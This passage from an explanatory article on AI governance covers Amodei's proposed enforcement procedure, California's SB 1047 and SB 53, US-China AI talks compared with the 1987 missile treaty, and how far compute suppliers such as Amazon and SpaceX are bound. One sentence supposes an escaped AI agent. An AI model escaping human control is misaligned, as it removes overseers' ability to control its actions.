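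Amodei and the campaigners may still disagree about enforcement. Some campaigners would let the government block any model it chose. Amodei prefers a set procedure that requires an agency to justify its decision, for example to a court. He argues that agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax because nothing forces them to be rigorous. That is plausible, but a procedure that takes months would give a company time to finish the training run.

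He also thinks SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, could pass only if at least one large AI company was "at least neutral". The author of SB 53, which became law in California a year later, had to compromise for the same reason. If he's right, a law that would spare developers from having to trust one another may still not pass until some of them stop opposing it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

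In June, three months before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American reported that the mechanism would need all the leading developers to take part and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed. The company loosely compared the idea to missile treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

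The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a useful comparison for an agreement to slow AI development. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years, much as evaluators now work inside AI companies. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2019, having publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014. Missiles are large and countable, but the two governments still never agreed on whether there had been a breach, and a training run leaves much less for a foreign inspector to see.

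The two governments announced nothing close to such a treaty in the autumn of 2026. The firmest step was an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei notes was included in the fact sheet the White House published after Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Axios also reported plans for a regular dialogue in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A hotline could keep an escaped AI agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country trains.

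After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

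These accounts are compatible, but none of them mentions the pace of development. They are weak evidence that either government would accept a slowdown and somewhat better evidence that both would discuss one.

### Whether any of this binds Amazon or SpaceX

Amazon hasn't signed the accord. SpaceX is covered through xAI, but only as a company that trains models. The four layers of control apply to a developer's own models, so SpaceX can lease chips to Anthropic and Google without checking what they train.

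Amodei's law would leave suppliers mostly alone too. It would apply to SpaceX because of Grok, but to Amazon only if the company's own models came close enough to the frontier. Parekh points out that a cap on compute would have directly reduced demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds don't. If an agency blocked one of Anthropic's training runs, Anthropic would still owe Amazon its minimum payments, and Amazon could keep building. Blocked runs might eventually reduce orders for new data centres, but only if developers couldn't find another use for the chips.

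Export controls restrict which Chinese customers can buy or rent advanced American chips, but Amazon and SpaceX can supply American developers with as many chips as those developers can pay for.
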